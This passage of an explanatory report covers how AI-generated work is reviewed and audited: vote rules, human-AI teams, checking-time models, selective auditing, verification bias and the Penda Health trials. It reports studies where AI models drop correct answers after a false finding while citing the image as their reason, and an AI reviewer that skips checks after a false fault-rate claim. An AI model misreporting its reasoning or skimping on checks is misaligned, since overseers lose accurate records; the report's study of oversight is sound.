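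Deference may also depend on how a finding reaches the second reviewer. In *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (Roy, Rashid and Mia, 2026), AI models answered yes-or-no questions about medical images and then received a false finding. Claude Opus 5, the most advanced of the four models, abandoned 10 of its 13 correct answers when the finding appeared as a radiologist's statement, but only 1 of 13 when it came from an image-analysis tool. The two versions also differed in format and delivery, so the radiologist's authority may not explain the difference, and the sample of 13 cases is very small.

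When the models switched to the wrong answer, they almost never wrote that the finding conflicted with what they had seen, and they usually cited the image as their reason. Anyone relying on the review records would see two reviewers who appeared to have reached the same conclusion independently, although one had copied the other.

An organisation can avoid much of this by hiding the first check's result until the second reviewer has recorded a verdict. It then needs a rule for combining the two verdicts.

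### Any flag or a majority?

The simplest rule is to hold back an output if any check flags it. This catches the most faults, but false alarms add up. If each check wrongly flags 5% of sound outputs, and these errors are independent, three checks will flag 1 − 0.95³ = 14% of them and ten checks will flag 40%.

A majority rule holds back a draft only if at least two of three checks flag it. This removes most false alarms, because two checks rarely make the same mistake by chance. The table compares the rules for the clinic's 10,000 drafts, again assuming that each check misses 10% of the easy faults and 70% of the hard ones:

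| Rule | Faults caught (of 300) | Hard faults caught (of 150) | False alarms | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 180 | 45 | 485 | 27% |
| Any of three | 248 | 99 | 1,383 | 15% |
| At least two of three | 178 | 32 | 70 | 72% |

The majority rule raises about 85% fewer false alarms than a single check and catches nearly as many faults. But it misses the 70 extra faults that the "any flag" rule would catch, and it is worse than a single check at finding hard ones. When most reviewers miss a fault, they outvote the one who notices it, so a majority would let through faults like the missing blood clot warning.

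The figure of 70 false alarms is also optimistic, because checks can share false alarms as well as misses. The Stanford grader kept marking clear instructions as ambiguous. If three graders all tended to make this mistake, a majority vote would confirm it.

Repeating the same check can increase false alarms without catching more errors. In an earlier experiment that Song describes, a second round of review by the same model produced 62% more false alarms but did not find a larger share of the errors. Song notes that the experiment has not been peer-reviewed.

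### People and AI reviewing together

A person and a language model should differ more than two language models do, so they are a promising pair. The largest real-world trial of this idea was at AAAI-26, an AI research conference that gave each of 22,977 papers one AI review alongside its human reviews. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues then surveyed authors, reviewers and the senior members who oversaw them (*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*, 2026).

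Among the reviewers and senior members, 46.6% agreed that the AI review had raised concerns a human would have had difficulty catching, and 49.4% agreed that it had overlooked points a human would probably have caught. When AI and human reviewers miss different problems in this way, few problems get past both. But only 13.8% of respondents said the AI review had changed their evaluation or interpretation of the paper. Some of the AI's valid criticisms may have been too minor to matter, or reviewers may have ignored them.

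The survey recorded impressions, and nobody counted the errors that each side had missed. It was also voluntary. The conference had more than 28,000 reviewers and senior members, who returned 1,434 questionnaires about AI reviews, so those with strong opinions may be overrepresented.

*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) simulates a different combination of checks, for the American food-assistance programme SNAP. From October 2027, states with payment error rates of 6% or higher will have to pay part of the cost of benefits. To prevent errors, experienced staff can check cases before the first payment. The simulation compares three ways of directing these checks. In the first, a statistical model ranks cases by risk, and staff search the riskiest ones. In the second, an AI reads every file and flags specific discrepancies for staff to check. The third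 combines the two, with staff checking the AI's flags first, starting with the riskiest cases, and then searching cases that have no flags.

The first two methods have different blind spots. Chohlas-Wood assumes that the AI flags 80% of the errors visible in a file, and that staff then correct 80% of those they check. The AI cannot flag a job that the applicant never mentioned:

| | Staff search part of a case | Staff check an AI flag |
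|---|---|---|
| Time | 10 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Chance of correcting a mistyped wage | 50% | 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% |
| Chance of correcting undisclosed income | 50% | 0% |

Of the 27 jurisdictions (states and the District of Columbia) that started at 6% or above, AI flags alone brought 19 below the threshold, risk-based review brought 25, and the combination brought 26. The combination's main advantage was its lower cost. In the typical jurisdiction where both it and risk-based review reached the target, risk-based review cost about seven times as much.

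The exception was the District of Columbia, which needed to eliminate about 57% of its payment errors by value but eliminated only 55%. One reason is that, in the simulation, staff who check a flag do not search the rest of the case. They might correct a mistyped wage and miss an undisclosed job, so a flag, like a green light, can end a search too early.

The study used no real AI tool, so the results depend on assumptions about how well one would work. Changing the types of error the AI can detect moves the number of jurisdictions that succeed with AI alone from 14 to 27. The combined method's advantage is more robust, since it cost less than risk-based review in most jurisdictions in every variation Chohlas-Wood tried.

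### Better than a person, but often worse than the AI

Experiments with real people are less encouraging. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, combined the results of 420 papers on people working with generative AI. On average, people with AI performed 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone. But in the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, people with AI performed 0.35 standard deviations worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever did better. If scores follow a bell curve, the average score with AI would beat about 70% of the scores of people working alone, but only about 36% of the better performer's scores.

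Both results can be true. Suppose an AI gets 90 of 100 cases right and a person working alone gets 75. The person then reviews the AI's answers, corrects 4 of its 10 mistakes and wrongly changes 12 of its 90 right answers. The final score is 82, which is higher than the person's score but lower than the AI's.

This loss happens because the person has the last word and can overrule a correct answer. If a clinic holds back every draft that either the grader or the clinician flags, the clinician can't release a draft that the grader correctly flagged. But the clinic then has to deal with false alarms from both.

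The results behind this average varied greatly between experiments, which covered many tasks besides finding faults. AI agents selected the papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked samples of only 30 papers at each stage. Still, they found the same pattern in their 2024 analysis, which covered almost entirely different studies, mostly of older kinds of AI.

People and AI did better together when they handled different parts of a task. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis, because those experiments may have differed in other ways too. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* summarises a health care meta-analysis of 52 studies by Liu and colleagues, which also found that teams outperformed both the clinician alone and the AI alone less often than expected. Teams did better when clinicians considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment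 than when the clinician or the AI handed the work to the other.

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) point out in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* that statistically combining independent human and AI judgements does outperform either alone. The two sets of judgements evidently contain different information, so the losses probably come from how people use the AI's advice.

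Berger and colleagues suspect that people in most experiments could never learn when to trust the AI. They reanalysed the 74 studies from the 2024 meta-analysis and found that only 10 had told participants the right answer after each case. When people saw the AI's explanations but got no such feedback, people and AI together did 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. With both explanations and feedback, they did 0.30 better, although the uncertainty range for that estimate includes no benefit. No study had deliberately varied the feedback, so other differences between the studies may explain the result.

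Clinicians who review drafts rarely get this kind of feedback, because they seldom hear about the faults they missed. A clinic could provide it by having a second person read a sample of the drafts each clinician has sent, then showing the clinician what they overlooked.

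## How much checking is worth doing, and which outputs should a person see?

A reviewer who spends longer on a draft finds more faults, but finds fewer in each extra minute than in the one before. At some point, another minute of checking is no longer worth the time. In the preprint *Counting the Bandages*, independent researcher Lijo (2026) calculates that point using mathematics that B. O. Koopman developed for the US Navy in the 1940s to plan searches.

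### The value of one more minute

Suppose an AI drafts a one-page brief of figures from company accounts, and an analyst checks it against the originals. If the brief contains a wrong figure, her chance of finding it within V minutes is

1 − exp(−V/d)

where d is the average time it takes to find a fault that is there. If d is 5 minutes, she has a 63% chance of finding the fault in 5 minutes, 86% in 10 and 95% in 15.

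A fault she finds costs R minutes to repair, and a fault she misses costs c minutes later on. In Lijo's example R is 10 and c is 600, so every fault she finds saves 590 minutes. If a share q of the briefs is faulty, her first minute of checking saves about q × 590 / 5 minutes on average. Checking pays only if that is more than one minute, so q must be above

q0 = d / (c − R) = 5 / 590 = 0.85%

Above this rate, she should keep checking until another minute of checking would save less than a minute, which happens after d × ln(q/q0) minutes. If 10% of the briefs are faulty, she should check each one for 5 × ln(0.10/0.0085), or about 12 minutes.

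| Share of briefs that are faulty | Best checking time | Share of faults found | Escape rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 17.8 minutes | 97% | 0.85% |
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 92% | 0.85% |
| 2% | 4.3 minutes | 58% | 0.85% |
| 0.5% | None | 0% | 0.5% |

As the AI improves from 30% faulty briefs to 2%, the analyst saves more than 13 minutes per brief, but surprisingly, just as many faults escape (last column). She stops checking a brief when the remaining risk of a fault has fallen to 0.85%, and with a better AI she reaches that point sooner. Fewer faults escape only once the AI is good enough that she doesn't check at all.

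An organisation can reduce escapes before then by making faults easier to find. If the AI linked every figure to its source and this halved d to 2.5 minutes, the escape rate would fall to 0.42%. The best checking time for briefs that are 10% faulty would also fall, to about 8 minutes.

### What the result depends on

Lijo's result depends on the assumptions that each draft has at most one fault that matters, that the chance of finding it follows the formula above, and that repairs introduce no new faults. It also depends on the reviewer knowing the true fault rate, counting the full loss from a missed fault, and setting her checking time in advance rather than stopping at the first fault.

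If the reviewer stops at the first fault, the escape rate rises slightly as the AI improves, from 0.60% when 30% of drafts are faulty to 0.84% when 2% are. With other detection formulas, the escape rate also changes as the AI improves.

The formula also holds d fixed, which may be too optimistic because a better AI may make fewer obvious mistakes, leaving mostly ones that are hard to spot. If d doubled to 10 minutes, the escape rate would double to 1.7%, even though the AI made fewer mistakes.

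The assumption about costs may be the least realistic, because someone else often bears the consequences of an escaped fault. If an escaped fault takes up only 60 minutes of the analyst's own time, her personal threshold is 5 / (60 − 10) = 10%. She would then have no reason to check when 10% of briefs are faulty, although the organisation would want her to spend 12 minutes on each. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) uses a different model and reaches a similar conclusion, that workers whose private costs differ from the institution's can rationally delegate too much and check too little, even without automation bias.

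Checking everything also limits how much time AI can save. Lijo applies this to GDPval, OpenAI's test of AI on professional tasks, where an expert took 404 minutes to do a task and 109 to review an AI's version. Even if GPT-5's work had always been perfect, reviewing all of it would have limited the process to being 3.6 times faster. *The Checking Problem* (2026), on AI in regulated firms, argues that a tool can pay for itself under full review when checking takes much less time than doing the work, as when it copies fields from documents, but not when checking takes nearly as long as making the decision.

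### Trusting the AI too much

If 10% of the briefs are faulty but the analyst believes only 1% are, she checks each for less than a minute. This saves about 12 minutes per brief, but the escape rate rises from 0.85% to 8.5%, and the extra faults take 46 minutes per brief to deal with later, a net loss of about 34 minutes. Overestimating the fault rate by the same factor of ten would lose only about 7 minutes.

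Lijo tested the effect of such a false belief on an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5. The reviewer checked briefs that each contained nine figures from three companies' accounts, and it could look up one line of a company's accounts at a time. It was instructed to count each lookup as 3 minutes and each missed error as 10 hours. Checking all nine figures therefore takes 27 minutes, which is worthwhile only if more than 4.5% of briefs are faulty.

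Lijo planted a wrong figure in 30% of the 40 briefs. When the reviewer was told the true rate, it checked every brief and missed no wrong figures. When it was told that 3% were faulty, it looked nothing up for 29 of the briefs and missed wrong figures in 9 of the 40. The false rate saved about 21 minutes of checking per brief but lost 135 minutes to missed errors.

The AI reviewer's main mistake was relying on the claimed 3% rate. If that rate had been true, a full check would not have been worth doing. Adding an instruction to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified hardly helped. In 26 of 40 reviews, the AI called the 3% figure unverified but then checked nothing, and wrong figures still got through in 17.5% of briefs.

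The experiment supports the prediction that too much trust makes work faster and worse, though it doesn't confirm the whole model. The formula predicts that checking time rises gradually with the fault rate, but in a separate test with truthful fault rates, reviewers checked either nothing or everything in 96% of reviews. Nine lookups revealed every planted fault, so the experiment could not test whether some faults still escape a reviewer who checks sensibly.

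Lijo tested one AI model on one kind of task and gave it the costs in its instructions, so the result is also not direct evidence about people. A clinician with a queue of drafts isn't told the costs, and she may check less because she is tired or busy, whatever she believes about the fault rate.

### How many clean drafts before checking can stop?

Under the formula, the analyst can stop checking once the fault rate is below 0.85%. Somebody has to audit drafts to find out whether it is. If k drafts in a row are clean, the organisation can be 95% confident that the fault rate is below q when (1 − q)^k is no more than 0.05. For q = 0.85%, that takes 352 thoroughly checked drafts, all clean. The number of drafts needed is approximately 3 divided by the threshold.

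An AI that is good enough can still easily fail this test. An AI with a true fault rate of 0.5% has only a 17% chance of producing 352 clean drafts in a row, and one with a rate of 0.1% has a 70% chance. If the audit finds one fault, the organisation needs to audit about 560 drafts in total to reach the same confidence.

The result also depends on how many of the faults the auditors catch. If they catch only a third, as the physicians did with faulty replies to patients, finding no faults in 352 drafts shows only that the true fault rate is below about 2.5%. The result also applies only to the kind of work audited, so a company that changes the AI's instructions or moves it to harder tasks can't assume that the old audits still hold.

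Sometimes the test shows that a review is wasteful. In another part of Lijo's study, the smaller model Claude Haiku 5.5 wrote 140 briefs without an error, which put its fault rate below 2.1%. Only 67 clean briefs would have been needed to show that the rate was below the experiment's threshold of 4.5%. Sonnet found nothing to correct when it reviewed Haiku's drafts, and this setup cost 2.2 times as much and took 3.2 times as long as having Sonnet write the briefs alone.

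### Choosing what people see

Most organisations have too few reviewers to check every output, so they need a rule for choosing which ones a person sees. They can choose at random, or based on what is at stake, how confident the AI is, or whether two checks disagree.

Random selection gives every output the same chance of review, but it is inefficient. Reviewing 20% of outputs at random catches about 20% of the faulty ones at best. If an organisation wants at least 90% of faulty outputs to be reviewed, it has to review 90% of all outputs.

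The checking formula implies that outputs should be selected for checking by their stakes. With d at 5 minutes and R at 10, checking is worthwhile above a fault rate of 10% if an escape wastes one hour, 0.85% if it wastes ten hours, and 0.08% if it wastes a hundred. An AI that is wrong 3% of the time could therefore handle appointment reminders without checks, but not doses of enoxaparin. The stakes can be hard to recognise in advance. For example, a message about a swollen calf may look like a routine question about recovery when the swelling could be a sign of a blood clot.

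Some faults are also easier for reviewers to correct than others. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of choosing 144 answers to review from a set of 720, half of which were wrong. The first ranked answers by how likely they were to be wrong. The second also factored in how serious the error would be and how easily someone could correct it from the available evidence. Both caught about 40% of the wrong answers, close to the maximum possible with 144 reviews, but the second selected about 102 errors with a clear correction, compared with 43 for the first.

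Despite that gain, the second ranking left more serious errors unreviewed. In one run it selected none of the answers that overstated how widely a finding applied, because these were hard to repair. A clinic should be cautious about using this ranking, since a clinician can hold back a dangerous draft without knowing how to fix it. The study was also a simulation with planted errors, and no people reviewed the answers.

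### Confident mistakes

An AI's stated confidence is cheap to collect, and it does help. Wang (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, had three small language models answer numerical questions about company accounts. One way to measure confidence was to show a model its own answer and ask whether it was true. Another was a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity while it writes and estimates whether the answer is correct. For one of the models, Qwen3-8B, reviewing the 20% of answers that looked most doubtful gave these results:

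| How reviewers' answers were chosen | Share of all wrong answers caught | Share of confident wrong answers caught |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 20% | 20% |
| By the model's assessment of its own answer | 37% | 23% |
| By the probe | 45% | 40% |

"Confident" here means that the model repeated its answer in all eight further attempts. About 63% of Qwen3-8B's wrong answers were confident, and the model's own assessment was barely better than random selection at catching them. Llama-3.1-8B's assessment was much worse than random, catching only 7% of its confident wrong answers.

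The probe did better, but it works only for organisations that run the model themselves, and it lost much of its accuracy on a different set of financial questions. Larger models may also judge their own answers better than these models did.

A model's confidence can also be a poor guide on questions that experts find difficult. *Where Experts Disagree, Models Fail* (2026) tested how well models find implied references to laws in French court decisions. The models were no less confident where legal experts disagreed, and the gap between their confidence and accuracy was about twice as large in those cases. Sending experts only the low-confidence outputs could therefore keep some of the hardest cases from them.

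### When two checks disagree

*Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) argues that disagreement from a second model is a better warning of confident mistakes than the first model's confidence, because the second model did not produce the answer being checked. *The record is part of the task* (2026) offers some evidence for this. It studied software that classifies incident reports, using more than one record of the same case. Disagreement between the records revealed more of the software's errors than low confidence did, whether people reviewed 1% of cases or 30%. That analysis was exploratory, so it needs repeating.

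*Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) gives clearer evidence of how many errors disagreement between AI checkers catches and misses. An AI checker had accepted 14,274 medical claims, and an expert examined 100 of them without knowing the checkers' verdicts. Of the claims that a second AI judge disputed, 27.3% were wrong, compared with 2.2% of those chosen at random.

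Disputed claims are a good place for an expert to start. But the study's overall estimate that 3.2% of accepted claims were wrong implies that only about 4% of the claims were disputed and that these contained about a third of the errors. The rest were in claims that both checkers accepted. These shares are rough because the expert found only five errors in total.

Adding more AI judges helps less than it would if their errors were independent. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges, so the ten provided about as much evidence as 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) = 3.5 independent judges. Agreement among AI judges is therefore a weak reason to skip human review of an important output. *LLM-Assisted Review Prioritization for German Statutory Health Insurance Websites* (2026) uses disagreements between two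 models to build a queue for human review, but still has specialists judge the highest-stakes medical and legal cases.

### Why some checks must stay random

Selecting outputs for human review by stakes, confidence or disagreement leaves the rest unread. If the selection rule misses a new kind of fault, the organisation has no way of noticing until someone complains.

Suppose software flags 2,000 of the clinic's 10,000 drafts, including 200 of the 300 faulty ones. Staff read all the flagged drafts and a random 400 of the other 8,000, and for simplicity they recognise every fault they see. They should find about 5 faulty drafts in the random sample. Since they read one in 20 of the unflagged drafts, they estimate that the software missed about 100 faulty ones. If the number of missed faulty drafts tripled the next month, the flagged drafts might look the same, but the random sample would contain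 about 15 faulty drafts instead of 5.

Pooling the two groups overstates the clinic's fault rate. Its staff found 205 faults in 2,400 drafts, or 8.5%, but the true rate is 3%. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that the estimate has to account for how the outputs were selected and how large each group is.

Checking a random sample can also correct the rule that selects outputs for review. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which people review every output below a confidence threshold and a small random share of those above it. Each fault found by a random check raises the threshold, so people review more outputs, while each fault found below the threshold lowers it slightly.

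The size of these steps depends on what share of faults the organisation will allow to skip review. If it allows 10% and randomly checks 5% of the confident outputs, a fault found by a random check moves the threshold 170 times as far as a fault found below the threshold. This is partly because each fault found by a random check represents about 20 among the confident outputs.

In the long run, this keeps the share of faults that skip review close to the chosen limit, even if the confidence scores are poor, as long as faults occur at a steady rate. In most of the researchers' tests, the share stayed close to the limit, though it went slightly over in one set designed to fool automated graders. But the method assumes that reviewers recognise every fault they see, so the limit doesn't cover faults that reviewers look at and miss.

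### When output doubles and review capacity does not

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by the number of pull requests (proposed code changes) each engineer completed. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21 to 44, and the company's total tripled because more developers were also contributing.

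The number of people reviewing code grew by only half, so each had about twice as many pull requests to review:

| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests, relative to early 2025 | 1 | 3.1 |
| Reviewers, relative to early 2025 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Share reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Share reviewed by AI | 19% | 84% |

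People did not review less in total. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, and the number approved without comment roughly doubled. But because there was so much more code, the number of pull requests no person reviewed grew about ninefold.

The share of changes that developers later reversed fell slightly, and AI-written changes were not followed by a disproportionate number of bug fixes. The AI reviewers may have caught enough faults to make up for the lost human review, or human reviewers may not have been catching many before. But He and colleagues point out that these measures miss many defects, outages and code that becomes hard to maintain. The researchers had no independent audit of a random sample, so they can rule out a sudden collapse in quality but not a gradual decline.

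The company also kept up partly by putting fewer changes through review with written human comments, which was the slow step. This was the main reason overall times recovered. The slowest tenth of changes that received such comments took at least 63 hours from start to finish before the increase, 114 at the peak and about 73 in 2026.

This evidence comes from one company with unlimited AI budgets and an unusually strong push to use them. Evidence from public projects is mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that in open-source AI projects, people reviewed AI-assisted pull requests less often than other pull requests, typically by 8 percentage points. The gap disappeared after the study adjusted for how much each contributor submitted. Among the heaviest users of automation, however, the share of their pull requests that people reviewed fell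 from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

He and colleagues recommend that companies set targets for review as well as output, and decide in advance which changes can go ahead without human review. The checking formula shows why the choice matters. Suppose the analyst's team has time to check 100 briefs a week for 12.3 minutes each, and 10% are faulty. About one faulty brief gets through. If the number of briefs doubles and the team spends half as long on each, about six get through. If it checks 100 fully and passes the other 100 unchecked, about eleven do. When the briefs are all alike, shorter checks on everything work better, as long as the reviewers actually read them. When some briefs are riskier or more important than others, the team can do better by spending more time on those.

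## How is it shown that a review process works?

The rate at which developers fix or reverse changes is weak evidence of how well a software company's review works. An organisation that wants better evidence can choose from several designs, each of which answers a different question:

| Design | What it can show | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Planted faults | What share of known faults reviewers catch | Real faults may be harder to find than the planted ones |
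| Blind second review | What the first reviewer missed | The second reviewer may miss the same things |
| Randomised trial | Whether adding a review changes an outcome | A trial that is too small can miss a real effect |
| Before-and-after comparison | Whether results changed when the review began | Something else may have changed at the same time |
| Work logs | What people did with each output or warning | Clearing a warning is not the same as correcting a fault |
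| Incident reports | How a particular fault got through | They cover only faults that someone noticed and reported |
| Surveys | Whether staff accept the process | People can like a check that doesn't work |

Planting faults is the only one of these designs in which the organisation knows in advance how many faults there are. But it tests only for faults that someone has thought of. If a clinic plants ten wrong names and its reviewer catches nine, the clinic has learned little about whether she would notice missing advice on urgent care. If the clinic runs the test during ordinary work, it must also make sure that no planted fault reaches a patient.

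A blind second review tests the process on real faults. Another person checks the same outputs without seeing the first verdict, and the organisation counts the faults the first reviewer missed. The count is accurate only if the second reviewer is much more thorough than the first or has more time.

### Faults that never enter the count

The clinic's reviewer catches 180 of 300 faulty drafts. If a senior doctor examines only the drafts the reviewer flagged, and patients complain about 6 of the faulty drafts she missed, the clinic knows of only 186 faults. The reviewer's sensitivity then appears to be 97% (180 of 186), although it is really 60% (180 of 300).

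Researchers who study medical tests call this *verification bias*. It occurs when the cases that a test flags are more likely to get the definitive check than the cases it passes. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* gives an example in which 500 people have a scan for cancer:

| | People | Had a biopsy | Biopsy found cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
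| Abnormal scan | 100 | 75 | 50 |
| Normal scan | 400 | 40 | 5 |

Among people who had a biopsy, the scan detected 50 of 55 cancers, a sensitivity of 91%. But only a tenth of the people with normal scans had a biopsy. If the rest had cancer at the same rate, the scan would have missed about 50 cancers, not 5. Scaling up the abnormal scans in the same way gives about 67 detected cancers, so the sensitivity is 67 out of 117, or 57%.

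The bias also makes the scan look worse at recognising healthy people. The scan wrongly flagged 25 of the 60 healthy people who had a biopsy (42%), but the scaled-up figure is about 9%. An organisation that examines only flagged outputs may therefore think its check misses almost nothing and raises too many false alarms. It might then make the check less strict and let more faults through.

The correction depends heavily on the five cancers found among people with normal scans. With so few, the number of missed cancers could plausibly be anywhere from 17 to 107, which puts sensitivity between 38% and 80%. As the paper's title says, statistical corrections are inadequate when there are few false negatives (missed cases). The calculation also assumes that doctors chose the 40 people at random. If they chose those who seemed most ill, the calculation overestimates the number of missed cancers.

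Researchers often overlook verification bias. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites one review that found it unrecognised in 26% of 145 studies from 1976 to 1980, and another that found it in 54% of 112 studies in major journals.

A less obvious version arises when every output gets a second check, but unflagged outputs get a weaker one. A clinic might have a doctor examine each flagged draft and count every other draft as sound if nobody complains within a month. According to *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, using a better reference test for flagged cases than for the others makes a test look better at both detecting disease and recognising healthy people. The clinic can avoid both versions by having a doctor examine a random sample of unflagged drafts just as closely.

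### Estimating the faults that two reviewers both missed

Evaluators can also use two independent reviews to estimate how many faults neither reviewer found. The method, called *capture-recapture*, comes from counting wild animals. Biologists catch and mark some fish, release them, and check what share of a second catch is marked.

Suppose one reviewer finds 40 faults in a set of drafts, another finds 30, and 20 are on both lists. The second reviewer found 20 of the first reviewer's 40 faults, so she seems to catch about half of what is there. If her 30 faults are half of the total, the total is 60:

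estimated total = 40 × 30 / 20 = 60

Together they found 40 + 30 − 20 = 50 different faults, so about 10 remain unseen.

This method works only if the second reviewer is no more likely to find a fault the first reviewer found than one the first reviewer missed. That condition fails when some faults are harder than others for both reviewers to find. Suppose half of the clinic's 300 faulty drafts have easy faults and half have hard ones, and two reviewers each miss 10% of the easy faults and 70% of the hard ones. Each finds 180 faults, and about 135 are on both lists. The estimated total is 180 × 180 / 135 = 240. The reviewers have found 225 between them, so the clinic would conclude that 15 remain, when 75 do.

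The estimate is too low because the overlap consists mostly of easy faults, which makes both reviewers look more thorough than they are. It is also too low when reviewers discuss the drafts beforehand. A fault that no reviewer could find, such as one that depends on a fact missing from the file, doesn't affect the estimate.

Other mistakes push the estimate up. If two reviewers specialise in different kinds of fault, their lists will overlap less and the estimated total will be too high. False alarms have a similar effect because they usually appear on only one list. If each reviewer in the first example had reported five false alarms that the other had not, the correct calculation would be 35 × 25 / 20, or about 44 faults instead of 60. Someone therefore has to confirm each finding before calculating the estimate. When the reviewers work in the same way, it is safest to treat the result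 as a minimum.

### An AI that reviews clinicians

Researchers have used most of these designs at Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a one-year internship, provide most of the care there. The AI there reviews the clinicians' decisions, so the studies show what an added layer of review can do, but not how well people review AI.

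The tool, AI Consult, uses GPT-4o. When a clinician finishes part of the patient's record, such as the diagnosis or the medication, the model reads the record and returns a colour. Green means no concern, yellow comes with a comment that the clinician can ignore, and red opens a warning that she has to acknowledge before continuing, though she doesn't have to change her decision.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared clinicians with and without the tool over about 11 weeks. Penda randomly assigned the tool to half of the clinicians in each clinic. The study reports 39,849 visits, but its two groups add up to 39,579. A panel of 108 physicians rated the records of 5,666 randomly chosen visits without knowing which group each came from. In the main seven-week period, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and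 13% fewer treatment errors.

Because the sample was random, the physicians also examined records that the tool had passed. They found diagnostic errors in 46% of the visits where its last response on the diagnosis was red, 35% where it was yellow and 21% where it was green. If they had examined only the red visits, they would have missed the errors in diagnoses the tool had approved. The colours did not predict errors in the choice of medical tests, which occurred in about 30% of visits whichever colour came last.

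The work logs help to explain how the tool affected clinicians. Penda also ran the tool for the clinicians without access, but hid the responses from them. At first, 35–40% of visits in both groups ended with at least one red response unresolved. Penda then began coaching the clinicians who had the tool and showing them how they ranked against their colleagues on this measure. Their rate fell to 20%, while the other group's stayed at about 40%. Without the hidden responses for comparison, Penda could not have ruled out a change in the patients or the season as the cause of the fall.

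After Penda introduced an earlier, simpler rule-based tool, adherence to guidelines rose from the national baseline of 40% to over 90% within a year. Penda was running other quality programmes at the same time, so the tool may not account for all of the rise.

Even with a comparison group, the log doesn't show that care improved, because a clinician can clear a red warning either by changing the treatment or by typing in a detail she had left out. Penda was ranking her, so she had a reason to clear it.

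The survey is even weaker evidence. All 36 clinicians who had the tool and responded said it improved the care they gave, but 21 others did not respond, and clinicians can't easily tell which of their patients would have done worse without it.

Staff filed 12 patient safety reports during the study, 7 in the group with the tool and 5 in the other. These are far too few to compare the groups, but they show how a check can fail. One patient died in each group after the tool had produced several red responses. In one case, Penda had hidden the responses as part of the comparison. In the other, the display was not yet reliable, and it is unclear whether the clinician saw the responses. In three other cases, the tool failed to suggest a safer treatment.

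### Who judged the errors, and from what

The physicians rated written records, and the tool changed what clinicians wrote. By the end of the study, a typical note was about 600 characters with the tool and 490 without. A clinician who asks the same questions but records more of the answers will appear to make fewer errors. This probably matters most for history-taking, where errors fell by 32%, but a fuller note can also make a diagnosis look better supported.

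Two physicians rating the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error, with agreement of only 0.22 to 0.29 on a form of kappa. Random disagreement usually makes a real difference look smaller when raters don't know which group a visit belongs to. Suppose the true error rates are 30% without a tool and 20% with it, and raters notice 70% of errors but also mark 20% of sound visits as faulty. They will report error rates of 35% and 30%, which halves the difference. The low agreement therefore casts more doubt on the exact size of Penda's improvement than on its direction.

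Korom and colleagues also had two AI graders, GPT-4.1 and o3, rate the records. On history-taking errors, both agreed with the physicians slightly more than the physicians agreed with each other, but their ratings showed a larger benefit from the tool. Treatment errors fell by 22% in GPT-4.1's ratings and 19% in o3's, compared with 13% in the physicians'. The researchers suggest this may be because clinicians had revised their notes in response to one language model and another then graded them. An organisation that uses similar models to review work and to measure the improvement could overstate the benefit of its review.

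OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study, took part in the analysis and selected the physicians. Since the physicians didn't know which group they were rating, choosing lenient ones would not by itself have favoured the tool. OpenAI's influence on what to measure and how to present the results is harder to rule out, so a separate trial with a different funder was valuable.

### Better records, but no clear effect on patients

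That trial came out in June 2026 as *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult, and enrolled 9,691 patients. The Gates Foundation funded the trial.

The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days. Treatment counted as a failure if the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis. Research assistants who did not know which group each patient was in telephoned patients on days 3 and 14. Two Kenyan family physicians then judged each reported event from a summary that did not identify the group, and a third decided if they could not agree.

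Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients with the tool and 2.0% without it. Yet when the expert panel rated 2,000 records, the odds that the recorded diagnosis was appropriate were 74% higher with the tool, and the odds for the treatment plan were 71% higher. The two studies measured outcomes at several distances from the patient:

| Measure | With the tool | Without | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits that ended with a red response unresolved | about 20% | about 40% | 2025 |
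| Diagnostic errors in the records | about 29% | about 35% | 2025 |
| Treatment errors in the records | about 49% | about 57% | 2025 |
| Patients not feeling better after 8 days | 3.8% | 4.3% | 2025 |
| Treatment failure within 14 days | 2.2% | 2.0% | 2026 |
| Death or hospital admission within 14 days | 0.3% | 0.4% | 2026 |

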